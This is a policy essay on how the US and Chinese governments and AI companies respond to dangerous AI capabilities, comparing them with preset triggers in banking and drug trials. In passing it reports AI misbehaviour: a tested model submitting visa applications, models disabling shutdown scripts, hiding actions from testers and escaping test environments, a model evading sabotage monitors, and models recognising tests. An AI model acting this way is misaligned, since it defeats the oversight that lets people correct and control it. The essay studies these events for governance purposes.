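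Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. They also cite Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

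Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). A company that writes its own rules knows what is practical, but it is unlikely to include requirements it would strongly dislike.

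### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It soon told companies to report and immediately correct any "rogue behavior" by their systems. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) quotes a State Department spokesman who attributed this instruction to an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", which does not specify a penalty.

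The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of models (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report's scope is broader than that of the June order, which focused on hacking.

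On 3 December the six companies and the task force set dates for the commitments in their accord. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

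### How long the government took

The table counts days from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since 7 April | Apparent trigger | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | 56 | Mythos Preview | No |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 | A jailbreak | Yes, for Anthropic until 30 June |
| 26 June | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | 80 | Government request | No |
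| 3 August | Framework reported final | 118 | Deadline in the June order | No |
| 29 September | Accord with six companies | 175 | Hacking incidents and public pressure | No |
| 4 October | Task force | 180 | Follow-up to the accord | No |
| 3 December | Dates for the accord's commitments | 240 | Meeting with the companies | No |
| 31 December | Deadline for hiring auditors | 268 | Date agreed on 3 December | No |

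Fifty-six days is very fast compared with the three years that Britain took to tighten its rules on lending platforms, or China's almost five.

But response delay runs until a rule changes behaviour, and the June order required nothing of companies. The licence requirement, after 66 days, was the first measure that clearly changed what a company did, and it applied to one company for 18 days. OpenAI limited its release after 80 days, but in response to a request. The delay for the accord's audits will be longer than 268 days, because hiring an auditor doesn't make a model safer until the auditor finds a problem and the company fixes it.

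The starting date also makes the government's response look faster. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute was already estimating that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. If that was the first credible warning, the June order came more than six months later. If task length doubled every 4.7 months, as the institute later estimated, it would grow by about a third in 56 days and by a factor of 3.7 in 268 days.

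### What set off each step

Officials had not planned for most of the events that triggered these policies. The June order does not name Mythos Preview, but almost everything in it concerns hacking, and the administration had shown little public interest in reviewing models before April. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) justified the order by pointing to models that can find unknown flaws and write working attacks with little human help. A jailbreak prompted the June licence requirement, and the visa applications prompted the October reporting directive. Officials may have decided beforehand which events would make them act, but they did not publish a list.

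The 60-day deadline worked better, leading officials to produce a framework, at most a weekend late, without a new accident forcing them to act. The task force's 120-day deadline may work similarly. But a deadline for finishing a document doesn't help officials recognize when a particular model has become too dangerous to release.

Tightening rules in response to unplanned events also leaves room for lobbying. The calls reportedly made before 21 May may have helped cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. That does not show the donation affected policy, but written criteria would make such influence easier to rule out.

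Unpublished thresholds also leave room for officials to act on grudges. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and the Secretary of War had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Ball could not tell whether the June restriction was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* quotes someone familiar with the administration's thinking who complained that Anthropic had not tried hard enough to understand its "ideological differences" with the government. A public threshold would have let anyone check whether Fable crossed it.

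### Is it licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. But the White House wrote into the order that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". On the day of the accord, Trump also promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

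The White House is technically right, since a developer can ignore the framework and release a model without violating the order. But the denial only limits how officials may read one section of the order, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Commerce used such a power ten days later to impose a licence requirement. Linklaters adds that a president can easily change or repeal an executive order, so voluntary rules may not stay voluntary.

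Since that episode, other developers know that if they refuse a government request, Commerce could take their models off the market by letter, without warning, as it once did with two models. Export controls may therefore work as a penalty default, a fallback harsh enough to push companies to cooperate even when cooperation is officially voluntary. Anthropic promised to coordinate future launches as part of a deal to get its models back on the market.

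The real test of whether the system is voluntary would be a company declining to take part and releasing a powerful model anyway. The system would be voluntary if the company faced no consequences, but Conner would be right if officials blocked the model. No such case is publicly known, and there may never be one if companies expect to be punished.

The review process may be too opaque to count as licensing. California's robotaxi companies know which permits they need and which agency issues them, whereas AI developers face a classified threshold, an unpublished procedure and a possible letter from the Commerce Department. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rule-making and accountability. That discretion lets the government act quickly, which is valuable when AI abilities double within months.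 But companies can't plan around rules they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are too strict or too lenient.

### Quick response or good luck?

A supporter of tolerance can argue that this is how the approach should work. The government let AI develop, saw a specific danger and responded within months, with no known catastrophe in between. By waiting, officials also learned what to look for. Rules written in January 2025 might have focused on the wrong danger, whereas the June order came after a model had shown strong hacking skills.

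One explanation is that Anthropic gave the government time to act by not selling Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April. If the company had done so, criminals could have been using the model while officials were still drafting the order. Officials might then have moved faster, since they blocked Fable 5 within days of its launch. So for closed models, the government may have depended less on luck than the dates suggest. If Anthropic had instead published Mythos Preview's parameters, the government could not have recalled the copies, even by acting on 8 April.

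Developers have reasons to be careful, so Anthropic's decision was not just luck. They don't want the blame for a wave of attacks, and on 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a model over safety concerns. But Ball's point about profits gives them a reason to release sooner, since every week of restraint costs money. Relying on restraint also gets riskier as more companies reach the same ability. In an invented example, if each of six companies independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back a dangerous model, the chance that all six would do so would be 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent.

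Luck matters most for open-weight models. They lag closed models in hacking by four to seven months, which would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The government had a framework by August, but a Chinese developer has little reason to submit a model to the NSA. Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in Raschka's December comparison, did not sign the accord.

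Commerce might have a stronger legal case against publishing a model than it had against Fable, because giving foreigners the parameters themselves is probably a release of technology. But export rules make an exception for software that is already widely available, so Commerce would have to act before the developer published. The June order lets the developer decide whether to tell the government in advance.

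## China: cycles of loosening and tightening in AI policy

Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government before launching a generative AI service that could shape public opinion. These binding pre-release checks began almost three years before the United States set up voluntary ones. But the Chinese checks mostly concern chatbots' answers about politics, and the government has been much slower to regulate dangerous abilities such as hacking.

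### Why Chinese regulation swings

The legal scholar Angela Zhang describes a three-phase cycle in Chinese regulation in her book *High Wire* (2024). For years regulators were very lenient with internet companies. In October 2020 they began a crackdown that spread from finance to shopping, ride-hailing, food delivery and tutoring. They eased off in early 2022, after technology companies had lost about $2 trillion in market value.

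Her explanation, set out earlier in *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022), is that information moves poorly up the hierarchy. China's top leaders are generalists who rely on regulators to tell them about problems. Because the regulators answer to those leaders, they avoid punishing the biggest firms in an industry the leaders are promoting and have little reason to report bad news. Censorship suppresses many complaints from the public, and the companies lobby the leaders directly. As a result, a problem can grow for years before anyone at the top takes it seriously.

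Once the leaders order action, officials have the opposite incentive. Each agency wants to prove its loyalty and extend its powers, and the courts rarely restrain it. News of the damage also reaches the leaders slowly, so the crackdown goes on too long and ends abruptly.

Ant Group, the owner of Alipay, shows both halves of the cycle. The central bank had been tightening its oversight of firms like Ant since 2018, Angela Zhang told The Wire China. Yet Ant came within two days of the world's largest share offering, at a valuation of about $320 billion, before regulators stopped it. On Christmas Eve 2020, the competition regulator announced in a single sentence that it was investigating Ant's affiliate Alibaba. Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13 per cent the next trading day, which cost investors over $100 billion. The regulator eventually fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and the shares rose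 on the announcement, according to Hendrix's interview *How China Regulates Tech* (2024).

Some China experts doubt that regulation was the main purpose. Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette suggest that the campaign gave officials a chance to show their loyalty before the 2022 Communist Party congress. Angela Zhang thinks the regulators had sound reasons to act but handled it badly. Both views could be true, since officials may use a real problem to impress their superiors.

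The hierarchy doesn't make a sharp swing inevitable, though. The central bank is part of the same state, but it tightened its rules on payment firms gradually, while regulators in most other parts of the internet economy had spent a decade avoiding the question of how to regulate.

### Four eras of AI policy

The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras.

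| Era | Dates | What began it | Main policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go | 2017 to early 2020 | National AI plan of 2017 | Investment, subsidies and very few rules |
| Crackdown | 2020 to late 2022 | Confidence in Chinese AI and a wider campaign for political control | Rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media |
| Catch-Up | Late 2022 to early 2025 | ChatGPT and a weak economy | Softened rules on generative AI |
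| Crossroads | Early 2025 onwards | Release of DeepSeek-R1 | Rapid adoption, with content labels and closer control of leading firms |

Carnegie argues that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel behind. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 shocked them because they had believed China was level with or ahead of the United States. China's economy grew only 3.1 per cent that year, and new American export controls threatened its supply of advanced chips.

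The economic half of Carnegie's explanation fits the start of the crackdown poorly. Growth fell to 2.3 per cent in 2020 and recovered to 8.4 per cent only in 2021, so a strong economy better explains why the campaign could continue than why it began. Carnegie makes no firm prediction for the current era, because the two conditions now point in opposite directions. DeepSeek's model restored confidence in Chinese AI, but venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025.

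In Angela Zhang's account, China's leaders act late because nobody tells them about the harm, whereas in Carnegie's they could be well informed and still tolerate it because they want growth. Better reporting of AI harms would shorten the delay if Zhang is right, but might achieve little if Carnegie is.

### The AI rules, 2022–2026

The table lists the main AI rules and how long each took to arrive.

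| Rule | What prompted it | Delay | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | A news app's content, April 2018 | Almost 4 years | Tighter |
| Synthetic media, January 2023 | Fear of deepfakes, by early 2020 | About 3 years | Tighter |
| Generative AI, August 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 8½ months | Tighter than before, looser than the draft |
| Human-like chatbots, 2026 | Emotional dependence and risks to children | No clear starting date | Tighter for children, otherwise softer than planned |
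| Agents, 2026 | Autonomous agents such as OpenClaw | Standards only proposed | Towards tighter |
| Ethics review, 2026 | Risks from research | About 3 years after a general draft | Tighter, at least on paper |

The first rule traces back to April 2018, when app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, for spreading inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed an algorithm that recommended what people liked, regardless of its accuracy or quality. Officials ordered the company to add human oversight, according to Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. ByteDance had to respond quickly, but no general rule applied to the rest of the industry until 2022.

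That rule required platforms to let users switch off personalised recommendations. Other parts, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The rule also created a register of algorithms, and Carnegie thinks running it taught officials which information was useful and which demands were technically feasible. Officials applied what they had learned when they reused the register for generative AI.

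The rule on synthetic media required labels on AI-generated content and real-name registration for users of deepfake services. Carnegie describes the early worries about deepfakes as largely theoretical, so regulators acted without waiting for a disaster. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the rule with two other agencies five days before ChatGPT came out.

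The same regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023. They would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which no developer of a language model could do. Scholars held meetings and published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final text came out three months later with many of the changes they had asked for. The state's economic planning commission was its second signatory.

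The final rule also left out AI that companies use internally or sell only to other businesses. Officials had approved 11 firms within two weeks of the rule taking effect. By January 2024 they had approved about 40 of the 238 large language models that Chinese developers had introduced, though many of the others may not have needed approval. Lawyers told Angela Zhang that by then many firms only had to file their assessment with a local office. She reads the rule as a signal to investors and junior officials that Beijing wanted the industry to grow.

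Companies influenced this text, which suggests that Chinese regulation is not purely top-down. Cheng and Lim (2025) argue in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* that AI companies help shape the rules, and that local governments use subsidies and selective oversight more than coercion. But a local government that subsidizes a company's growth may be reluctant to report the company's failures, as happened with the lending platforms.

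The 2026 rule on human-like chatbots followed a similar course to the generative AI rule. According to AI Safety in China's newsletter article *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final version softened several requirements but banned virtual partners for minors and required parental consent for children under 14. According to a University of Cologne blog, a chatbot must remind users after two hours of continuous use, and its provider must alert users who seem to be growing dependent. The provider must also carry out a security assessment when its service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

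Those user numbers could work as a threshold for regulating a harm that grows with the number of lonely or young users, but not for regulating a model that could help one person carry out a serious attack.

China's response to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, has so far consisted more of documents than of obligations. After a series of warnings about agents such as OpenClaw, a standards body published a 90-page report that listed 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. The government also issued regulations on ethics review for AI in 2026. Angela Zhang had found the earlier system hard to assess, because universities and companies largely reviewed themselves. If officials try out ethics review in a few places first, they will need to avoid favoring richer sites, as they usually do.

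China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that officials also stepped up enforcement in 2026, led by rules on labelling AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025. The apps they penalised include the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

### Selective tolerance

Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, presents this record as a fast, targeted way to respond to risks as they appear. Regulators write a narrow rule for one kind of product, see how it works and apply what they learn to the next rule. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, also thinks the United States could learn from this approach. Zhang puts great weight on growth and titled one article "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" (Carnegie's translation).

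In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview from around the time her book came out, Angela Zhang warned that China's lax approach "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow". She thinks that by the time leaders notice an AI danger, it may be very costly or difficult to reverse. She also predicted that regulators would avoid aggressive action against large AI companies.

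On speech, the record supports Zhang Linghan. The generative AI rule took effect eight and a half months after ChatGPT appeared, whereas detailed rules on peer-to-peer lending came almost five years after the first official warning. Within three months of ChatGPT's release, officials had blocked Chinese platforms from offering it. They acted without waiting for chatbots to cause unrest because they had worried about algorithms and public opinion since 2018 and had an agency whose main job was to control information.

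China's tolerance was selective. The government regulated political speech early, and children's use of chatbots after companion services had spread, but it largely left research and business uses alone. A single label such as "strict" or "lax" is nearly useless for China, because a country can be among the strictest in the world on one AI risk and among the most relaxed on another.

### Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks

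Chinese officials know about the more severe risks. The country's first AI safety framework, issued in 2024, warned about loss of control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the 2025 version told developers to prepare ways to revert to an earlier model if a new one misbehaved.

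The third version came out on 14 September 2026. TC260, a national standards committee, wrote *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their actions from testers, and broke out of test environments into real systems. It warns that AI lets unskilled people carry out complex cyberattacks and that existing defences may fail. It also acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. Wagner and Lindblad (2026) reported in *AI Safety in China* that the regulator that month also drew attention to the risks of combining AI with biology.

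But the framework is non-binding guidance that calls innovation the first priority, repeats the "inclusive and prudent" formula, and promises to study common principles for catastrophic risks. The binding assessment for public chatbots dates from 2023 and, in Angela Zhang's analysis, deals mainly with controlling information. Its exemption for internal use matters more now than in 2023. American models broke into other companies' systems during testing in the summer of 2026, and a Chinese model that did the same would be exempt because it would not yet count as a public service.

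Company disclosures provide little of the missing information. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading Chinese developers. It found published safety results for only 31, nine of which had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Many of the 857 were presumably small models or minor updates, and companies may have run tests without publishing them. Even so, much of the public evidence about Chinese models' hacking skills comes from British and American government testers.

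The official warning about loss of control is now about two years old, and no binding rule requires developers to test for that risk before release. At the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated, the hacking tasks that AI can complete would become about 34 times longer in two years. Angela Zhang's worry about delay therefore looks justified for these risks, although China has had no known AI disaster that would confirm it.

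Her explanation fits less well. She expects leaders to act late because the hierarchy keeps bad news from them, but President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Chinese officials also asked for access to Claude Mythos Preview and failed to get it, according to ChinaFile's expert discussion *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* The leaders seem to have heard about the risks, partly from abroad, and still preferred guidance to binding rules. That is closer to Carnegie's account, in which competition and a weak economy hold back regulation. News of particular failures inside Chinese companies could still be failing to reach the leaders.

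More rules may be coming. In July the government began work on a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) linked the benchmark to concerns such as data leaks and false answers. *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (AiSeek, 2026) reported in November that officials were planning safety standards and legislation, without a timetable. Scholars have already drafted three AI laws, one of which would require companies that provide agents to let users revoke an agent's authority and stop it. An expert draft of China's personal information law appeared in 2019 and the law passed in 2021, so a similar process for an AI law could take about two years.

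### What the Chinese record can show

China's experience is good evidence that an AI industry can grow under early binding rules. Chinese developers have had to register public chatbots since 2023, and in December 2026 their best open-weight model was only about three months behind the leading closed models. But the state was also investing in the industry, and officials softened the most demanding rule before it took effect. A strict duty to test for dangerous abilities might also slow developers more than a duty to filter political answers.

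It is much harder to tell from the record whether the rules make AI safer, because China publishes too little about enforcement. The regulator registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, but those figures leave out applicants that were rejected or left waiting. The 238 could be almost all of 250 applicants or a small share of 2,000. Even if the number of rejections were known, outsiders could not tell whether the regulator rejected services for unsafe abilities or for answers about Taiwan.

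The lack of known disasters is also weak evidence, because censorship may hide some accidents and companies do not have to disclose what goes wrong in their laboratories. To judge the system, researchers would need to know how many applications officials refused or delayed, and why. They would also need a record of serious incidents that includes models still in testing.

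## Preset triggers in banking, drug trials and AI companies

A tripwire lets people agree on a response while they still have little to lose by agreeing, instead of improvising after a jailbreak or some other surprise. American banking law has used tripwires since 1991, and drug trials have used them for longer. Leading AI companies began writing tripwires for themselves in 2023, and their models have now reached several of them.

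### Savings and loans in the 1980s

American savings-and-loan associations took short-term deposits and lent the money as long-term mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates soared around 1980, many had to pay depositors more than they earned from borrowers. Much of the industry was soon insolvent at market prices. Regulators did not have enough money to pay off the depositors of so many failed firms, so they chose forbearance. The minimum capital requirement was already a preset threshold, but they cut it from 5 to 3 per cent between 1980 and 1982, as firms began to fall below it. They also loosened the accounting rules.

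Some firms recovered once interest rates fell. But the owners of an insolvent firm have little left to lose, which makes gambling attractive. Suppose a firm owes depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. Closing it now costs the government's deposit insurer $5 million. If it stays open, its owners can put everything into a property venture with a 20 per cent chance of raising the assets to $120 million and an 80 per cent chance of reducing them to $80 million. The owners keep any surplus and the insurer covers any shortfall, so the owners gain $4 million on average, while the insurer's expected loss rises from $5 million to $16 million.

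The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1991 that delay in closing insolvent firms had added about $66 billion to the cost of the clean-up. By the end of 1999, the clean-up had cost about $153 billion in total, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

### Prompt corrective action

Congress responded in 1991 with a law on "prompt corrective action", which ties a regulator's duties to a bank's capital. The table gives the main thresholds. The first ratio counts risky loans more heavily than safe assets. A bank that falls short on either ratio drops to the lower band.

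| Band | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of total assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital; limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
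| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulator must go further, for instance by forcing a share sale or merger or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulator must close the bank or take control within 90 days, unless it and the deposit insurer agree on a better course |

The last step deals with the mistake of the 1980s by letting a regulator delay only if it justifies the delay and another agency agrees.

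The 2008 financial crisis was the law's first severe test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that regulators were using the law about ten times as often as before the crisis. Yet every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never gone through the process.

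This comparison somewhat understates the law's benefits because it covers only banks that failed, and the law would have done the most good at banks that raised capital and survived. Most of the regulators and experts GAO interviewed thought it had encouraged banks to raise capital and had made closures more orderly. Still, its main purpose was to protect the insurance fund, and it did not prevent heavy losses.

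GAO's main explanation was that capital is a late signal. A bank's capital is the recorded value of its assets minus what it owes, and a bad loan can keep its full recorded value until the borrower stops paying. A bank with $100 million in assets, $8 million in capital and $7 million in unrecorded losses looks well capitalised. Once it records the losses, its capital falls to about 1 per cent of its assets, which drops it three bands at once. Examiners had often noticed risky lending or bad management much earlier, but how firmly they acted varied. According to UNSW's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework*, GAO described three options for improving the law. GAO urged regulators to consider extra triggers that would force them to act sooner.

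This kind of trigger was even less suited to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank did not have to count the fall in value of many of its bonds, so it was still officially well capitalised when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. A trigger based on AI accidents or financial losses would also come late, whereas a test of what a model can do might give a warning before any harm occurs.

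### Monitoring boards and stopping rules

In a large drug trial, doctors give some patients the new drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment. Usually neither the doctors nor the patients know who is getting which. An independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians reviews each group's results while the trial is running and recommends whether to continue. The sponsor, often the drug's manufacturer, makes the final decision.

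The trial's designers write stopping rules before they have any results. Suppose they would accept a serious side effect in 10 per cent of patients but not in 30 per cent, and tell the board to recommend stopping if at least 5 of the first 20 patients have it. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the board has about a 4 per cent chance of recommending a stop unnecessarily. If the true rate is 30 per cent, it has about a 76 per cent chance of catching the problem. Lowering the limit to 4 patients raises the chance of catching a dangerous drug to 89 per cent and the chance of a false alarm to 13 per cent. Reducing both errors would take more patients, so with only 20 the designers have to decide which error worries them more.

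The people running the trial have money, reputations and years of work at stake, so they do not decide alone. Someone who believes in the drug may put an excess of deaths down to bad luck when an outsider would be alarmed. Knowing the early results could also change which patients they enrol or how they judge a symptom, which would bias the trial even if everyone was honest.

The arrangement can work when a company has a great deal at stake. In December 2006 the monitoring board for a trial of about 15,000 people reported 82 deaths among patients taking Pfizer's new cholesterol drug torcetrapib with an older drug, compared with 51 among those taking the older drug alone. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug the same day, although it had hoped for enormous sales. The board could only recommend this, but a company that ignored such advice would have to explain itself to regulators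 and probably to a court.

AI companies can copy the independence of these boards more easily than their statistical methods. A trial board compares deaths in two similar groups, but someone judging whether a model could help a terrorist has no such groups and has to infer the danger from tests of related skills.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

An AI company's safety framework typically names dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company will need once a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

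OpenAI uses two levels of ability to trigger safeguards. A model with a "High" ability could make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training to produce a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A "Critical" ability would create a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert to design a novel pathogen. OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

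These thresholds are less binding than a capital ratio. OpenAI's automated tests have cut-off scores, but the scores only inform a decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", which in the September 2025 version covered weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also sets lower alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. GAO wanted this kind of earlier trigger for banks. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking. The company judged that the model was still below the critical level, but began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

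Anthropic's original 2023 policy linked models' abilities to "AI Safety Levels" (ASL). ASL-3 required stronger protection against theft of a model's weights and against its misuse for chemical or biological weapons. The table lists the main thresholds that models are known to have reached or approached.

| Threshold | Date | What the text required | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | May 2025 | Stronger security and protection against weapons misuse | Introduced both as a precaution, without being sure the model had crossed the threshold |
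| Google DeepMind, hacking alert | 2025 | A response before the critical level | More frequent tests and faster work on safeguards |
| OpenAI, High in biology | July 2025 | Safeguards before release | Refusals, blocked answers and account bans |
| OpenAI, High in hacking | February 2026 | Safeguards before release and for large-scale internal use | Refusals, automated filters and monitoring, strengthened with later models |
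| Anthropic, automated AI research | February 2026 (judged not reached) | A written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models | Published a report on sabotage risks anyway |
| OpenAI, Critical in hacking | August 2026 | Halt development until it had specified safeguards | Paused some work, tightened controls, then released the model |

The companies responded every time, so the frameworks are more than publicity. But until August 2026, the frameworks required safeguards that a company could add while continuing to develop its models. The threshold that GPT-6 Astra reached was a harder test because it called for stopping development.

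### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. When OpenAI published this definition in April 2025, a critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the threshold "sounds extremely high", but a model reached it within about 16 months.

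On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all of the model's work as an agent. It also promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

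On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and a significant share of other work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August. On 3 September, OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying customers access within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Only a small group of trusted testers got access to its most powerful hacking abilities.

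The evidence for the rating was strong but not conclusive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts gave Astra a goal but no further ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours, though experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to defeat the official version. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI applied the higher rating even though it could have used Irregular's result to argue that Astra fell short. Astra's later success in the British government's network tests supports the higher rating.

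It is harder to say whether OpenAI did what its framework required. In its favour, it acted on a suspicion instead of waiting for proof, and the delays were expensive. But it stopped only the work on Astra that failed its new security requirements. This could count as compliance if those requirements amounted to the framework's "Critical standard", but the framework left that standard for OpenAI to specify later, so outsiders had nothing to compare the requirements with. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was only starting the rewrite in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the system card still applied the old thresholds in September.

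The threshold was also not the only reason for the pause. OpenAI says the two-week halt in training came after the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a different model. Without that incident, OpenAI might have delayed training less in response to the Critical rating. These events could therefore suggest either that the tripwire worked or that an accident caused much of the response the tripwire was meant to trigger.

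Outsiders also know little about the people who apply the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, a few weeks before the Critical warning. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

One of the new safeguards is much closer to a preset trigger than the framework is. If automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. As in banking law, the default is to stop, and the people who want to continue have to show why. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The rule works only if the monitoring detects the breach, and in tests where OpenAI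 told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, the model sometimes escaped detection.

### Anthropic's third policy

Many readers took Anthropic's first policy to include a promise to stop. PC Gamer quotes it as saying that the safety levels implicitly required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, as a commitment to pause.

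The third version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises a public "roadmap" of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. In a later revision, Anthropic says it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but the revision does not require it to.

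One of the two main reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was that models came close to the thresholds without clearly crossing them. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory study also gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which weakens any trigger that depends on test results.

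The other reason was that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time models became this dangerous, but it found that the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness instead.

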